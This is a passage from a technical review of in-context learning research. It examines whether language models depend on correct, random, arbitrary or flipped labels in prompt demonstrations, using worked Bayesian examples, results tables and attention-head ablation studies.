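Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can interpret the sentiment prompt in only two ways. On the usual reading, a favourable review is labelled "positive" with probability 0.9 and "negative" with probability 0.1, and the reverse holds for unfavourable reviews. The flipped reading swaps the two labels. Pretraining has set the odds of the flipped reading at 1 to 10,000. A demonstration with a flipped label has probability 0.9 under the flipped reading and 0.1 under the usual one, so each such demonstration multiplies the odds of the flipped reading by 9.

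| Flipped demonstrations | Odds of flipped to usual reading | Probability of the flipped reading | Probability of "negative" for a favourable test review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 10,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 3 | 729 : 10,000 | 7% | 15% |
| 4 | 6,561 : 10,000 | 40% | 42% |
| 5 | 59,049 : 10,000 | 86% | 78% |
| 6 | 531,441 : 10,000 | 98% | 89% |

The model's preferred answer is still "positive" after four flipped demonstrations but becomes "negative" after five, since 9⁵ (59,049) exceeds 10,000. An experimenter who stopped at four would see no change in accuracy and might conclude that the model ignores labels. A much stronger prior only delays the switch, which takes eight demonstrations at odds of 1 to 10 million.

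If the same model is given 16 demonstrations with random labels, each flipped label multiplies the odds by 9 and each correct one divides them by 9. With eight of each, the odds return to 1 to 10,000, and the model answers according to its prior even though it took every label into account.

A model can therefore ignore random labels and still learn from consistent ones. This makes random-label results weaker evidence that models don't use labels, because a model doing Bayesian inference on the prompt would produce the same results and would still override its prior when the evidence was consistent. Real models don't follow the Bayesian calculation exactly, and the calculation is hard to reconcile with experiments in which the effect of flipped labels levels off as demonstrations are added.

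Random labels don't cancel out in every draw. In the invented case, the flipped reading wins if at least 11 of the 16 labels are flipped, which happens in about one draw in ten. With 64 demonstrations, the flipped reading wins in roughly one draw in four. A chance surplus of a few labels becomes more common as the prompt grows, so random labels should do more damage in longer prompts.

A test on a real model suggests that consistency matters for instructions too. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, 2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-235B up to 50 worked additions written with the wrong operator. When every example used the multiplication sign but gave the sum, the probability of the correct digits gradually stabilized as the number of examples grew. When the sign varied between multiplication, division and subtraction, the probability kept fluctuating even in long prompts. The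 experiment used a single test question and measured stability, not accuracy.

### Evidence from the rest of the prompt

Stanford AI Lab's explanation of the theory applies it to the results of Min and colleagues. Random labels would ruin ordinary supervised training, but in a prompt they remove only one source of information. The reviews, the set of labels and the format can still identify the concept. In the worked example, they rule out tasks such as topic classification before the choice between the usual and the flipped reading arises.

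On this account, robustness requires that the demonstrations point to a concept that covers the shifted data, and that pretraining has taught the model how that concept applies there. Four film reviews work as demonstrations for kettle reviews if the model infers that the task is to judge whether a review is favorable. If it infers something narrower, such as film criticism, it might treat "unpredictable" as praise for a kettle.

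Tong and colleagues give an example of demonstrations that fit more than one task. Pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris is consistent with naming either capitals or largest cities. The prior therefore determines which task the model performs, and the two tasks give different answers for the United States. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul would rule out capitals.

They tested a similar ambiguity with prompts that paired countries with sports. Some prompts used distinctive national sports, while others used sports that fit several rules. With eight demonstrations, Qwen3-235B scored 60% on the distinctive set and 20% on the ambiguous one. So even a model that only selects among known tasks can depend heavily on which demonstrations it gets, and a shift can expose an ambiguity that didn't matter on familiar data.

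### From selecting a task to learning one

In the theory of Xie and colleagues, pretraining supplies a fixed list of concepts. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) replaces the list with clusters of related tasks. Each task is a linear function, which multiplies the inputs by a set of coefficients to produce a number, and each cluster has its own typical coefficients and inputs. In an ideally trained model, demonstrations change how probable each cluster is, which is a form of selection, and shift the model's estimate of the coefficients within each cluster, which is a form of learning.

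Selection dominates when demonstrations are few, and learning takes over as they accumulate. A few demonstrations can therefore lower accuracy by leading the model to the wrong cluster, before further ones raise it again. Random labels should help as long as they lead the model to the right task, then hurt once there are enough of them for the model to start fitting the labels themselves. Lin and Lee report this pattern for random labels in Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and suggest that earlier studies missed it because they used too few examples. If they are right, the weak dependence on labels is partly due to short prompts.

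### Tasks with no prior probability

If the flipped reading had a prior of exactly zero, Bayesian updating on five demonstrations would multiply that zero by 59,049 and leave it at zero. Tong and colleagues state the general result that a task with zero probability under pretraining still has zero probability after any prompt, however many demonstrations it contains. The model can only mix the answers of tasks that had nonzero probability under pretraining. This formalizes the claim that robustness should vanish where pretraining supplies no prior.

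Xie and colleagues could test this because they created the pretraining data. They generated 1,000 artificial documents from five concepts, totaling about 10 million words in an invented vocabulary, and trained small models on them. Accuracy improved with more demonstrations when the prompts came from the same five concepts, but in-context learning failed when they came from five new ones.

This is harder to apply to commercial models, since nobody can list the tasks to which pretraining gave some probability. How much a theory excludes also depends on how it describes tasks. In Lin and Lee's model, nonlinear functions have no prior probability, but every linear function has some, however small, so enough demonstrations could lead the model to any linear function.

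A model may also handle an unfamiliar task by combining familiar parts. Xie and colleagues themselves suggest that a model might learn operations such as copying and reordering and apply them to new material. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) develops this idea and derives a mathematical bound showing how in-context learning can arise from ordinary next-word prediction when the pretraining text contains enough compositional structure, meaning larger patterns made of reusable smaller ones. Stanford AI Lab mentions that GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, which seems to require something of this kind.

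Tong and colleagues show how an agent, a model that works through a task in several steps, can complete a task with zero prior probability if each step has a nonzero prior probability. Errors add up across steps, so one unfamiliar step can spoil the result. In their test on seven-digit addition, Llama 3.2 3B did worse with a plan that included steps it couldn't do reliably than when asked for the answer directly. They supplied every plan and did not study how a model would find one.

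Failure on a new task is therefore easier to predict when the parts of the task are also unfamiliar. Labelling sports as animals is a new task, but its categories are familiar. The private-message task of Kossen and colleagues is a harder case because the relevant details can come only from the prompt.

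## Random labels: does it matter whether the demonstrations are correct?

The idea that prompted models depend little on the labels in their demonstrations comes mainly from Min and colleagues, who replaced correct labels with random ones in 26 datasets and saw only small losses in performance. Researchers who examined tasks individually, or tasks with many possible answers, have since found much larger losses.

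### The original experiment

Min and colleagues used six language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights up to GPT-3. They counted 12 models because they scored each one in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the test review. The channel method reverses this and picks the label that makes the review most probable:

$$\arg\max_{y \in C} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \ldots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

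Sixteen of the datasets were classification tasks, such as sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, and ten were multiple-choice. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, and the researchers averaged the scores over five random selections of demonstrations. To save resources, they ran GPT-3 on only six datasets, with three selections.

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points depending on the model, and by an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The loss was smallest, 0.1 to 0.9 points, for MetaICL, a small model further trained on prompts with demonstrations. In tests with 4 to 32 demonstrations, the loss stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, apart from one loss of 4.4 points with four. Scores hardly rose beyond eight demonstrations, even with correct labels. Min and colleagues suggest that more labelled data mainly helps with learning the mapping from inputs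 to labels, whereas a few examples are enough to convey the label space and the format.

Another test used prompts in which every label was wrong. MetaICL kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement on multiple choice but lost nearly ten points on classification.

The multiple-choice results are weak evidence about mappings. A question such as "What creates a valley?" has its own set of answers, so a wrong answer in one demonstration ("feet") contains no rule that could mislead the model on the next question. In a sentiment prompt, the same labels recur, so wrong ones can together imply a wrong rule.

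### What the demonstrations contributed

To find out where the improvement came from, Min and colleagues first replaced the inputs with random sentences from a news collection and kept the random labels. A catalogue note about a lithograph might then carry the label "neutral". Scores fell by a further 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups, the exception being MetaICL with direct scoring.

Next, they kept the real inputs and replaced the labels with random English words, such as "unanimity" and "wave". With direct scoring, results were 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the right set. With channel scoring, they were only 0 to 2 points lower, probably because a channel model doesn't have to produce the label itself. The format mattered too. Without any labels or without any inputs, the demonstrations were about as useful as none, or worse. But with direct scoring, MetaICL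 still got 95% of the usual improvement on classification from random news sentences paired with random labels from the right set.

Accuracy drops when the demonstrations use unrelated inputs, so a mismatched prompt can lower accuracy even when the labels matter little. However, random news sentences are a far more extreme mismatch than film reviews in a prompt about kettles.

### Large differences between tasks

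Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that averaging over datasets had hidden how much labels matter. They tested GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, on 17 classification datasets with 16 demonstrations. They varied the percentage *s* of correct labels from 0 to 100 and fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

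They call the slope β₁ the label-correctness sensitivity. It averaged 0.309 in their setting, so accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for each one-point drop in label correctness. On individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815.

The table shows accuracy on five of the datasets. Shuffled labels are the 16 correct labels randomly reassigned among the demonstrations, so each label appears as often as before but is assigned regardless of the input.

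| Dataset | Model | No demonstrations | Correct | Random | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-J | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| | GPT-NeoX | 74.5 | 88.3 | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Financial news sentiment | GPT-J | 29.6 | 71.0 | 20.2 | 44.8 |
| | GPT-NeoX | 21.9 | 80.2 | 33.6 | 57.6 |
| Type of question | GPT-J | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 |
| | GPT-NeoX | 21.2 | 67.4 | 42.6 | 36.2 |
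| Medical question pairs | GPT-J | 49.5 | 50.9 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| | GPT-NeoX | 49.5 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 49.9 |
| Hate speech | GPT-J | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 |
| | GPT-NeoX | 89.5 | 85.0 | 71.3 | 89.5 |

On film reviews, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 37 points and GPT-NeoX's by only 3. Some of that difference may be due to chance. GPT-NeoX scored 70.8 on the same reviews when exactly half of the labels were correct, 14 points lower than with random labels, even though the two conditions are nearly the same when there are only two possible labels.

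On medical question pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, the labels made almost no difference because both models were guessing. Yoo and colleagues found sensitivity below 0.1 mostly on tasks like this one, which the model could barely do. Min and colleagues likewise found that three of their models with direct scoring were not significantly better than guessing on many classification datasets, so they gave those results less weight.

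The most striking figure in the reply is an 80-point difference on the hate-speech dataset with GPT-J. It compares correct labels with entirely wrong ones, not random ones, but the full results give averages of 80.5% and 14.0%, a difference of about 66 points. Much of this comes from the proportions of the labels. Without demonstrations, both models had an accuracy of 89.5% and a macro-F1 of 47.2, exactly what a program would score by always giving the most common label. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of each label, so a label the model never gives counts as zero.) Entirely wrong labels make the rare label look common, so the models give it more often. Shuffled labels keep the proportions, and GPT-J did better with them than with correct ones. Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on such lopsided datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. Average sensitivity was lower but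 still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so the pairing of inputs with labels also mattered.

### How much of the gain comes from correct labels

A loss of eight points means more if demonstrations added 10 points than if they added 40. Yoo and colleagues therefore also calculated a ground-truth label effect ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{random}}{\text{correct} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

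Suppose a model scores 80 with correct labels, 72 with random labels and 60 with no demonstrations. The ratio is 8/20, or 0.4, so 40% of the gain from demonstrations depends on correct labels and 60% comes from the rest of the prompt. On film reviews, GPT-NeoX has a ratio of 0.24, based on the averages in the table. GPT-J scored lower with random labels than with no demonstrations, so its ratio would be about 2.5, but Yoo and colleagues limit the ratio to between 0 and 1.

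The ratio is misleading when demonstrations barely help. GPT-J's ratio on the medical questions is also 0.4, but it comes from differences of only 0.6 and 1.4 points. On hate speech, GPT-J did worse with correct demonstrations than with none, so the ratio is negative and the limit sets it to zero. A ratio of zero would suggest that labels made no difference, even though random labels lowered the score by 16 points.

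Channel scoring, more detailed task descriptions and correcting for the model's bias towards particular labels all lowered sensitivity, while more demonstrations raised it. Yoo and colleagues also compared five models from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3 and found that sensitivity rose with size up to about 6 billion weights and then levelled off. Other researchers have found that the gap between correct and random labels keeps growing with size. The two papers disagree partly because they measured performance differently. Min and colleagues used channel scoring for half of their results and macro-F1 for classification, while Yoo and colleagues mostly used direct scoring and accuracy.

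### Why random labels are a weak test

A label drawn evenly from *C* options is correct with probability 1/*C*, so about half of the random labels in a two-label task are right. At the average sensitivity of 0.309, the loss would be about 15 points with two labels, 21 with three and 26 with six. These figures are rough because sensitivity varies so much between tasks, but random labels are a milder treatment in tasks with fewer options.

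As in the Bayesian example, the wrong labels tend to cancel out the right ones, so an unchanged score doesn't show that a model ignores labels.

Experiments on artificial classification problems support the view that models can tolerate wrong labels without ignoring them. In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), models memorized the wrong labels when 20% of the labels in the context were flipped, and still classified new cases with perfect accuracy. They also generalized well with 40% flipped.

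### Newer models and tasks with many answers

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) repeated the original procedure on seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Three were transformers, which can draw directly on every earlier word and are the design used in GPT-3 and most other language models. Two were state-space models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary, and two were hybrids. They shuffled the answers among the demonstrations instead of drawing them at random. The table gives macro-F1 for four of the models with 16 demonstrations. The text-understanding tasks are 16 datasets from the original study, and the 17 recall tasks include naming a country's capital and translating single words.

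| Model | Design | Text: none | Text: correct | Text: shuffled | Recall: none | Recall: correct | Recall: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Transformer | 33.8 | 48.6 | 38.3 | 24.8 | 68.0 | 7.5 |
| Hymba-1.5B | Hybrid | 32.9 | 39.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 60.4 | 10.9 |
| Mamba-1.4B | State-space | 34.6 | 36.4 | 30.0 | 13.9 | 62.4 | 19.7 |
| Mamba2-1.3B | State-space | 34.1 | 34.5 | 29.0 | 20.5 | 60.7 | 19.3 |

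On text understanding, shuffling the labels lowered the seven models' scores by 4.9 to 10.3 points, and Wang and colleagues write that the effect of label correctness contradicts the findings of Min and colleagues. Model size can't explain the larger losses, since most of the models in the original study were bigger. The effect ratio is again useless for Mamba2, because correct demonstrations raised its score by only 0.4 points.

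Shuffling reduced recall scores from between 60 and 73 to between 7 and 20, and six of the seven models did worse than with no demonstrations. This is more surprising because recall tasks depend on facts that a model learned in pretraining, so a list of countries and capitals in any order might seem enough to identify the task. Shuffling the capitals of 16 countries leaves, on average, only one country with its own capital. With half of the pairs correct, Qwen2.5 still scored 60.7.

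These models evidently use the pairing of inputs with labels to work out which known task to perform. That doesn't fit the hypothesis that demonstrations select a known task through their inputs and labels alone, since shuffling changes only the pairing. It also doesn't show that the models learned anything new about capitals. Their knowledge came from pretraining, but their use of it depended on the demonstrations being mostly, or at least half, correct.

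Results for models that process speech are mixed. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), two such models still used the right output format when the labels were shuffled. They recognized speakers' emotions about as well as before, but their transcription became noticeably worse.

### One wrong example among several

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights on two tasks that models can't do without demonstrations. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to infer which from lines such as "8 ? 6 = 14". In the other, the model learns the meanings of invented words, such as that "zandolex" means purple. Without demonstrations, the models scored 32% to 42% on the arithmetic task, where guessing gives about 33%, and 3% to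 8% on the invented words. With four correct demonstrations, they scored 82% to 99% across the two tasks.

The researchers then corrupted a single demonstration, for example by putting "7 ? 2 = 5" among additions. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by 58 in the worst case. It still fell with eight demonstrations, although following the seven correct ones would have avoided any loss. When the corruption turned a correct answer on the arithmetic task into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama 3.2 3B.

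Jiao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states detected both rules in the early and middle layers, but a strong preference for either rule appeared only in late layers. They then disabled a few attention heads, which control how much a model draws on each part of the prompt. Disabling heads that reacted strongly to the corrupted example improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, while disabling random heads lowered it.

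Models trained only to fit mathematical functions are similarly sensitive. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025), models predicted a function's next value from 39 examples, and random noise in ten of them made the predictions significantly worse.

### Where the premise holds

The premise that correct labels matter little holds best for models up to GPT-3 on familiar tasks with few labels, and for multiple-choice questions, where there is no fixed mapping to learn. Even there, it is truer on average than for individual datasets. It is weaker for the small models from 2024 and 2025, and it fails on rule-inference tasks, where the model cannot know from pretraining which rule applies. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points to another exception, when developers retrieve demonstrations similar to the text they want to classify.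 Correct labels are then so informative that a simple program can work without a language model by copying the labels of the nearest examples.

There is little evidence on larger models. GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX were the two largest models in the experiments above, and each of the two 2022 studies tested GPT-3 on only six datasets. Lin and Lee did test GPT-4, and found that random labels hurt performance once the prompt contained enough of them.

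None of the experiments above included code-davinci-002, the model whose small robustness gaps the argument is meant to explain. On MRQA, the answer to each question is a piece of the accompanying passage, so there is again no fixed mapping from inputs to labels. Wrong answers in the demonstrations would plausibly do little harm there. Min and colleagues expected this for open-ended answers but left testing it to future work. The speech models' worse transcriptions are a reason to doubt this.

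## Arbitrary labels: recognizing a task or learning it

Arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" remove the familiar label words but keep the information in how inputs are paired with labels. Random labels remove that information, so they cannot be used to test how well a model uses it.

In Pan and colleagues' formula for task recognition, a model's answer depends on the set of inputs and the set of labels, but not on which label goes with which input. Task learning covers whatever the model gets from the pairs. The formula implies that recognition alone cannot beat guessing on arbitrary labels. Suppose one prompt has eight favourable reviews marked "bar" and eight unfavourable ones marked "foo", and a second prompt has the same reviews with the labels swapped. Because the sets of reviews and labels are the same, a model that only recognizes tasks must give a new review the same label in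 both prompts. That label is right in one prompt and wrong in the other, so the model's average accuracy is 50%. The argument requires equal numbers of each label. With twelve favourable reviews and four unfavourable ones, a model could match the more common label to the more common kind of review without using the pairs.

### Correct, random and abstract labels

Pan and colleagues compared three kinds of demonstration on 16 classification datasets covering sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and the relation between two sentences. Correct labels let a model both recognize the task and learn it from the demonstrations. Random labels should allow only recognition, while arbitrary labels, which they call abstract, should allow only learning. They tested four versions of GPT-3 without instruction tuning (350 million to 175 billion weights), four of Meta's LLaMA models (7 to 65 billion)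 and six OPT models (350 million to 66 billion). They randomly selected a separate set of demonstrations for each test example.

Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as prompts got longer. With eight demonstrations, even the smallest models did better than guessing, by about ten points for GPT-3 and five for OPT. In small models and short prompts, accuracy was mostly lower with abstract labels than with random ones. Extra demonstrations with abstract labels made hardly any difference in small models but raised accuracy steeply in large ones. With 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with abstract labels than with random ones. OPT-66B and davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, needed only 16 abstract-label demonstrations to match their accuracy with correct labels. LLaMA-65B improved in the same way but did not match its accuracy with correct labels.

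These results explain part of the disagreement over random labels. With small models and eight demonstrations, Pan and colleagues found no significant difference between correct and random labels, much as Min and colleagues had. The difference grew with model size because correct labels became more useful while random ones did not.

It is less clear whether recognition stops improving with size. A larger model may recognize tasks better but also follow wrong labels more closely, and the two effects could cancel out and keep scores flat. In the abstract condition, the prompts lacked a description of the task as well as meaningful label words. They contained only something like "Sentence" and "Label", while the other prompts asked questions such as "Is this hate speech?" The largest models' success without either kind of help is more impressive, but the label words alone may not explain the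 small models' lower scores.

### "Foo" and "bar"

Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on seven tasks with OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex models and Google's PaLM. They used 16 demonstrations per class. Replacing the usual labels with "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy a lot in small models and very little in large ones. Adding demonstrations also helped large models more than small ones.

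The average combines tasks with different results. On film reviews, financial news, question types, and subjective versus objective sentences, even small models could beat guessing with few demonstrations. On RTE, a natural language inference dataset, the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM did about as well as guessing with eight demonstrations per class, and only the 540-billion-parameter version did much better. On both RTE and hate speech detection, two earlier Codex models did about as well as guessing, while code-davinci-002 scored over 80%.

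For code-davinci-002, numbers, letters and names of fruit worked about as well as "foo" and "bar", and swapping which number stood for which class did not consistently hurt performance. Six ways of laying out the prompt gave averages between 77.9% and 87.7%. The smallest Codex model did worse when the layout named the task, for example with "Review" and "Sentiment" in place of "Input" and "Output". Wei and colleagues suggest that such words may encourage a small model to rely on its prior instead of learning the new labels.

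The two studies disagree about davinci. Pan and colleagues found that it was as accurate with abstract labels as with ordinary ones, while Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy than any smaller GPT-3 model. The studies used different datasets, labels and prompts, and neither isolated the cause of the disagreement. Wei and colleagues class every GPT-3 model as small because none overrode its prior even when all the labels in the prompt were flipped. Davinci also did no better than guessing on two of their tasks with ordinary labels, so the size at which a model starts to cope with arbitrary labels depends on the tasks researchers choose.

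Training matters as well as size. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, beat plain PaLM by 9.6 points on arbitrary labels at 8 billion weights and almost matched the 62-billion version. The gain did not extend to every task, and plain PaLM was 23 points better at telling subjective from objective sentences. Flan-PaLM also scored close to zero on most datasets with only one demonstration per class, possibly because it answered with words other than "foo" and "bar".

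### Attaching a label or learning a concept

Large models that succeed with arbitrary labels must be doing more than recognizing tasks, as Pan and colleagues' formula defines recognition. But the demonstrations may not have taught them the classes, since a model that can already tell praise from complaint only has to attach "foo" to one of them. Six new labels can be attached to six question types in 720 ways, and one demonstration of each type is enough to identify the right one. To learn a concept, a model would have to find the distinction itself among all the ways in which the demonstrations differ, such as length, subject, punctuation or tone.

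The steady gain from extra demonstrations might look like evidence of concept learning, but a model that only attaches labels would show it too if its existing distinction were unreliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can already sort reviews correctly 70% of the time. It sorts the demonstrations, checks which label occurs more often in each group, and applies that assignment to the test review, choosing at random if there is a tie. If *q* is the probability that it finds the right assignment, and its sorting errors are independent, its accuracy is

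$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q)$$

| Demonstrations | Probability of the right assignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | 78% | 61% |
| 8 | 87% | 65% |
| 16 | 95% | 68% |
| 32 | 99% | 70% |

With familiar labels, the same model would score 70% from the start. Its accuracy with "foo" and "bar" approaches 70% as the prompt grows, although its ability to tell a good review from a bad one never changes. Pan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their largest models. This example is one way to understand their concession that task learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

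Their results for different tasks fit this account. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly in natural language inference than in sentiment analysis, as one would expect if models represent sentiment better than the relation between two sentences. Inference may also be harder to identify as the task. Without a label such as "entailment", a model has to work out from the pairs that the question is whether one sentence follows from the other, not whether they share a topic. Under the formula this counts as learning because it uses the pairs, but the model may already have known the task from pretraining.

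Wei and colleagues also took away the meaning of the inputs. They kept "foo" and "bar" as labels but replaced words in the reviews and other texts with other words from the same prompt. Small models generally did no better than guessing once a quarter to a half of the words were replaced. Large models declined gradually, but with every word replaced, even code-davinci-002 and PaLM-540B could not beat guessing on any task except classifying question types. Their success with intact text therefore depended on understanding it, as it would if they were attaching labels to concepts from pretraining. But failing this test does not rule out concept learning, because a new vocabulary and 32 short examples leave little to learn from. Wei and colleagues doubt that a person could reliably solve it either.

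### Copying from a similar demonstration

A model could also succeed with arbitrary labels without using a general rule, by finding the demonstration most like the test input and repeating its label. Extra demonstrations would then help because they make a close match more likely.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, found this behaviour in models with up to 40 billion weights. To judge whether a model had recognized a task, they translated its internal state at each label into words and checked how high a word for the task ranked. After the demonstrations "France, Paris" and "Germany, Berlin", "capital" ranked first at one layer. For two tasks that the models did not recognize by this measure, classifying question types and emotions, they put the test input itself, with a wrong label, among 12 demonstrations. The models often repeated the wrong label, and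 the larger ones did so almost every time. When no demonstration resembled the test input, models tended to give the label of the first demonstration.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced "Paris" with "bar" and "Berlin" with "foo", and the trace of "capital" disappeared. This is weak evidence about arbitrary labels in general, and about sentiment prompts in particular, because France and Germany do not belong to different classes, so the new labels left no task to recognize. Including the test input among the demonstrations is also an extreme case, since real demonstrations are rarely so similar to it.

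Copying should work less well when the data shift, because fewer demonstrations resemble the test input. Wei and colleagues' test on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, is useful here because every answer had to be "foo" or "bar". The table shows accuracy for four InstructGPT models, from smallest to largest, on 100 test reviews per condition.

| Demonstrations → test reviews | text-ada-001 | text-babbage-001 | text-curie-001 | text-davinci-001 |
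|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 80 | 91 | 94 | 93 |
| SST-2 → Rotten Tomatoes | 54 | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Rotten Tomatoes → SST-2 | 44 | 61 | 90 | 92 |

The two smaller models did well with arbitrary labels when the demonstrations and test reviews came from the same dataset, but their accuracy fell towards or below 50% when the datasets differed. They seem to have relied on resemblance to the demonstrations, or on some other feature that does not carry over from one dataset to the other. The two larger models lost at most four points, which is within the margin of error for 100 reviews. They had evidently tied "foo" and "bar" to something both datasets share, most plausibly sentiment.

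The larger models were robust here even though they needed the pairs in the prompt to answer, so a model can be robust without ignoring the labels. Robustness could still come partly from pretraining, if the prompt assigns the labels and pretraining supplies the stable distinction they refer to. The evidence for this is narrow, since both datasets contain film reviews and the shift between them is mild.

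### Separate attention heads

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities inside six models with 3 to 34 billion weights. A model has an output vector for every word and favours the words whose vectors best match its internal state. Each attention head adds a vector **a** to that state. The researchers scored every head in two ways:

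$$\text{recognition} = \lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{Y}\, \mathbf{a} \rVert, \qquad \text{learning} = \frac{\text{average over } y' \neq y^* \text{ of } \mathbf{a} \cdot (\mathbf{w}_{y^*} - \mathbf{w}_{y'})}{\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{Y}\, \mathbf{a} \rVert}$$

The recognition score measures how much of the head's output lies in the space spanned by the label words, such as "positive" and "negative". The learning score measures how strongly that output favours the correct label *y*\* over the wrong labels *y*′. Here, **w** is a word's output vector.

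They then disabled the top 3% of each kind of head, about 30 of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that came from the label set fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Without the learning heads, accuracy fell by about 30%, while that share fell by only about 10%. The recognition heads overlapped heavily with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what came after them. The recognition heads were also similar across datasets, while the learning heads varied from one task to another.

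Yang and colleagues' recognition and learning scores match Pan and colleagues' abilities less closely than their names suggest. For Pan and colleagues, a model that recognizes sentiment classification also answers correctly from its prior. Yang and colleagues count only favouring the allowed words as recognition, and they count choosing the right one as learning even if the demonstrations didn't affect the choice. A head that reads "grinning" in the test review and pushes towards "positive" would get a high learning score with or without demonstrations. The learning heads did attend mainly to the test input. In Llama 3 8B, they were also in earlier layers than the recognition heads, at layer 17 of 32 on average against layer 26, which makes sense if the model works out the answer before settling on a word for it.

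In other experiments, the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, and removing the learning heads then barely affected accuracy. This suggests that the heads depend on the demonstrations, although scrambling may already have lowered accuracy so far that removing the heads could not lower it much more. When numbers replaced the labels, removing the learning heads lowered accuracy about as much as before, while removing the recognition heads for the original words had little effect. This would be expected if the learning heads carry a distinction such as sentiment, which later parts of the model can express in whatever labels the prompt uses.

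With flipped labels, removing the learning heads raised accuracy. Yang and colleagues explain that flipping invalidates the original mapping that these heads capture. But a mapping learned from the prompt should flip with the labels, so if their explanation is right, the heads seem to hold something closer to a prior.

Ablations can therefore show that a model uses partly separate components to restrict its answer to the allowed words and to choose among them, which accuracy scores alone would not reveal. They can't show whether the choice comes from pretraining or from the prompt, because the heads were formed in pretraining in either case. To find out, researchers would have to keep the test input fixed, change which labels go with which inputs in the demonstrations, and check whether the same heads produce a different output. None of the ablations measured a robustness gap.

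The way researchers score answers also affects how important recognition looks. When Yang and colleagues added the output of the recognition heads to zero-shot prompts, accuracy rose to roughly the level that demonstrations produce. Their models could answer with any word. An evaluation that compares only the allowed labels spares the model the part of recognition that involves identifying those labels, so recognition in this sense would contribute less to its scores.

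### Competition during pretraining

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, studied how task recognition and task learning develop by testing versions of 11 models saved at different points in pretraining. The models had 410 million to 12 billion weights. Following Pan and colleagues, they measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract labels. They counted an interval between two saved versions as competition if one score rose and the other fell, each by more than one point. They defined the intensity of competition as the fall divided by the rise, so a four-point rise in one score and a two-point fall in the other gives 0.5.

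Wang and colleagues found competition between recognizing a task and learning it in every model they examined for such competition, in some during more than half of the intervals. Models with more intense competition tended to have lower final accuracy with correct labels (correlation −0.591). In Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, competition was less intense in larger models, with one exception. The researchers suggest that larger models have room to develop both abilities without sacrificing one for the other.

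The evidence for competition is weak. Two unrelated scores that fluctuate at random would move in opposite directions about half the time, so frequent opposite movements don't show that one ability suppresses the other. The measured rate of competition is also unstable. For Pythia-6.9B, it was 12.5% with eight saved versions, 37.5% with 16 and 53.1% with 32, while for MiniCPM-2B it fell from 62.5% to 37.5%. With only 11 models, a correlation of −0.591 narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

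Wang and colleagues also combined two saved versions of the same small model, the one that scored best on random labels and the one that scored best on abstract labels, and weighted their predictions by those scores. Combining two versions of Pythia-1B this way reached 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for the finished model and 51.7% for Pythia-12B. This is only limited evidence that the two abilities complement each other, because two versions chosen at random already reached 52.7%. Most of the gain over the finished model therefore came from combining two versions at all, and less than a third from picking the versions that were best at each ability.

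## Flipped labels: when demonstrations override the prior

Flipped labels make the demonstrations contradict the model's prior. With correct labels, both lead to the same answer, and arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" have no usual meaning for the demonstrations to contradict. Some models follow flipped labels against their prior, but researchers disagree about which models can, partly because they measure it in different ways.

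### Two ways to score the same answers

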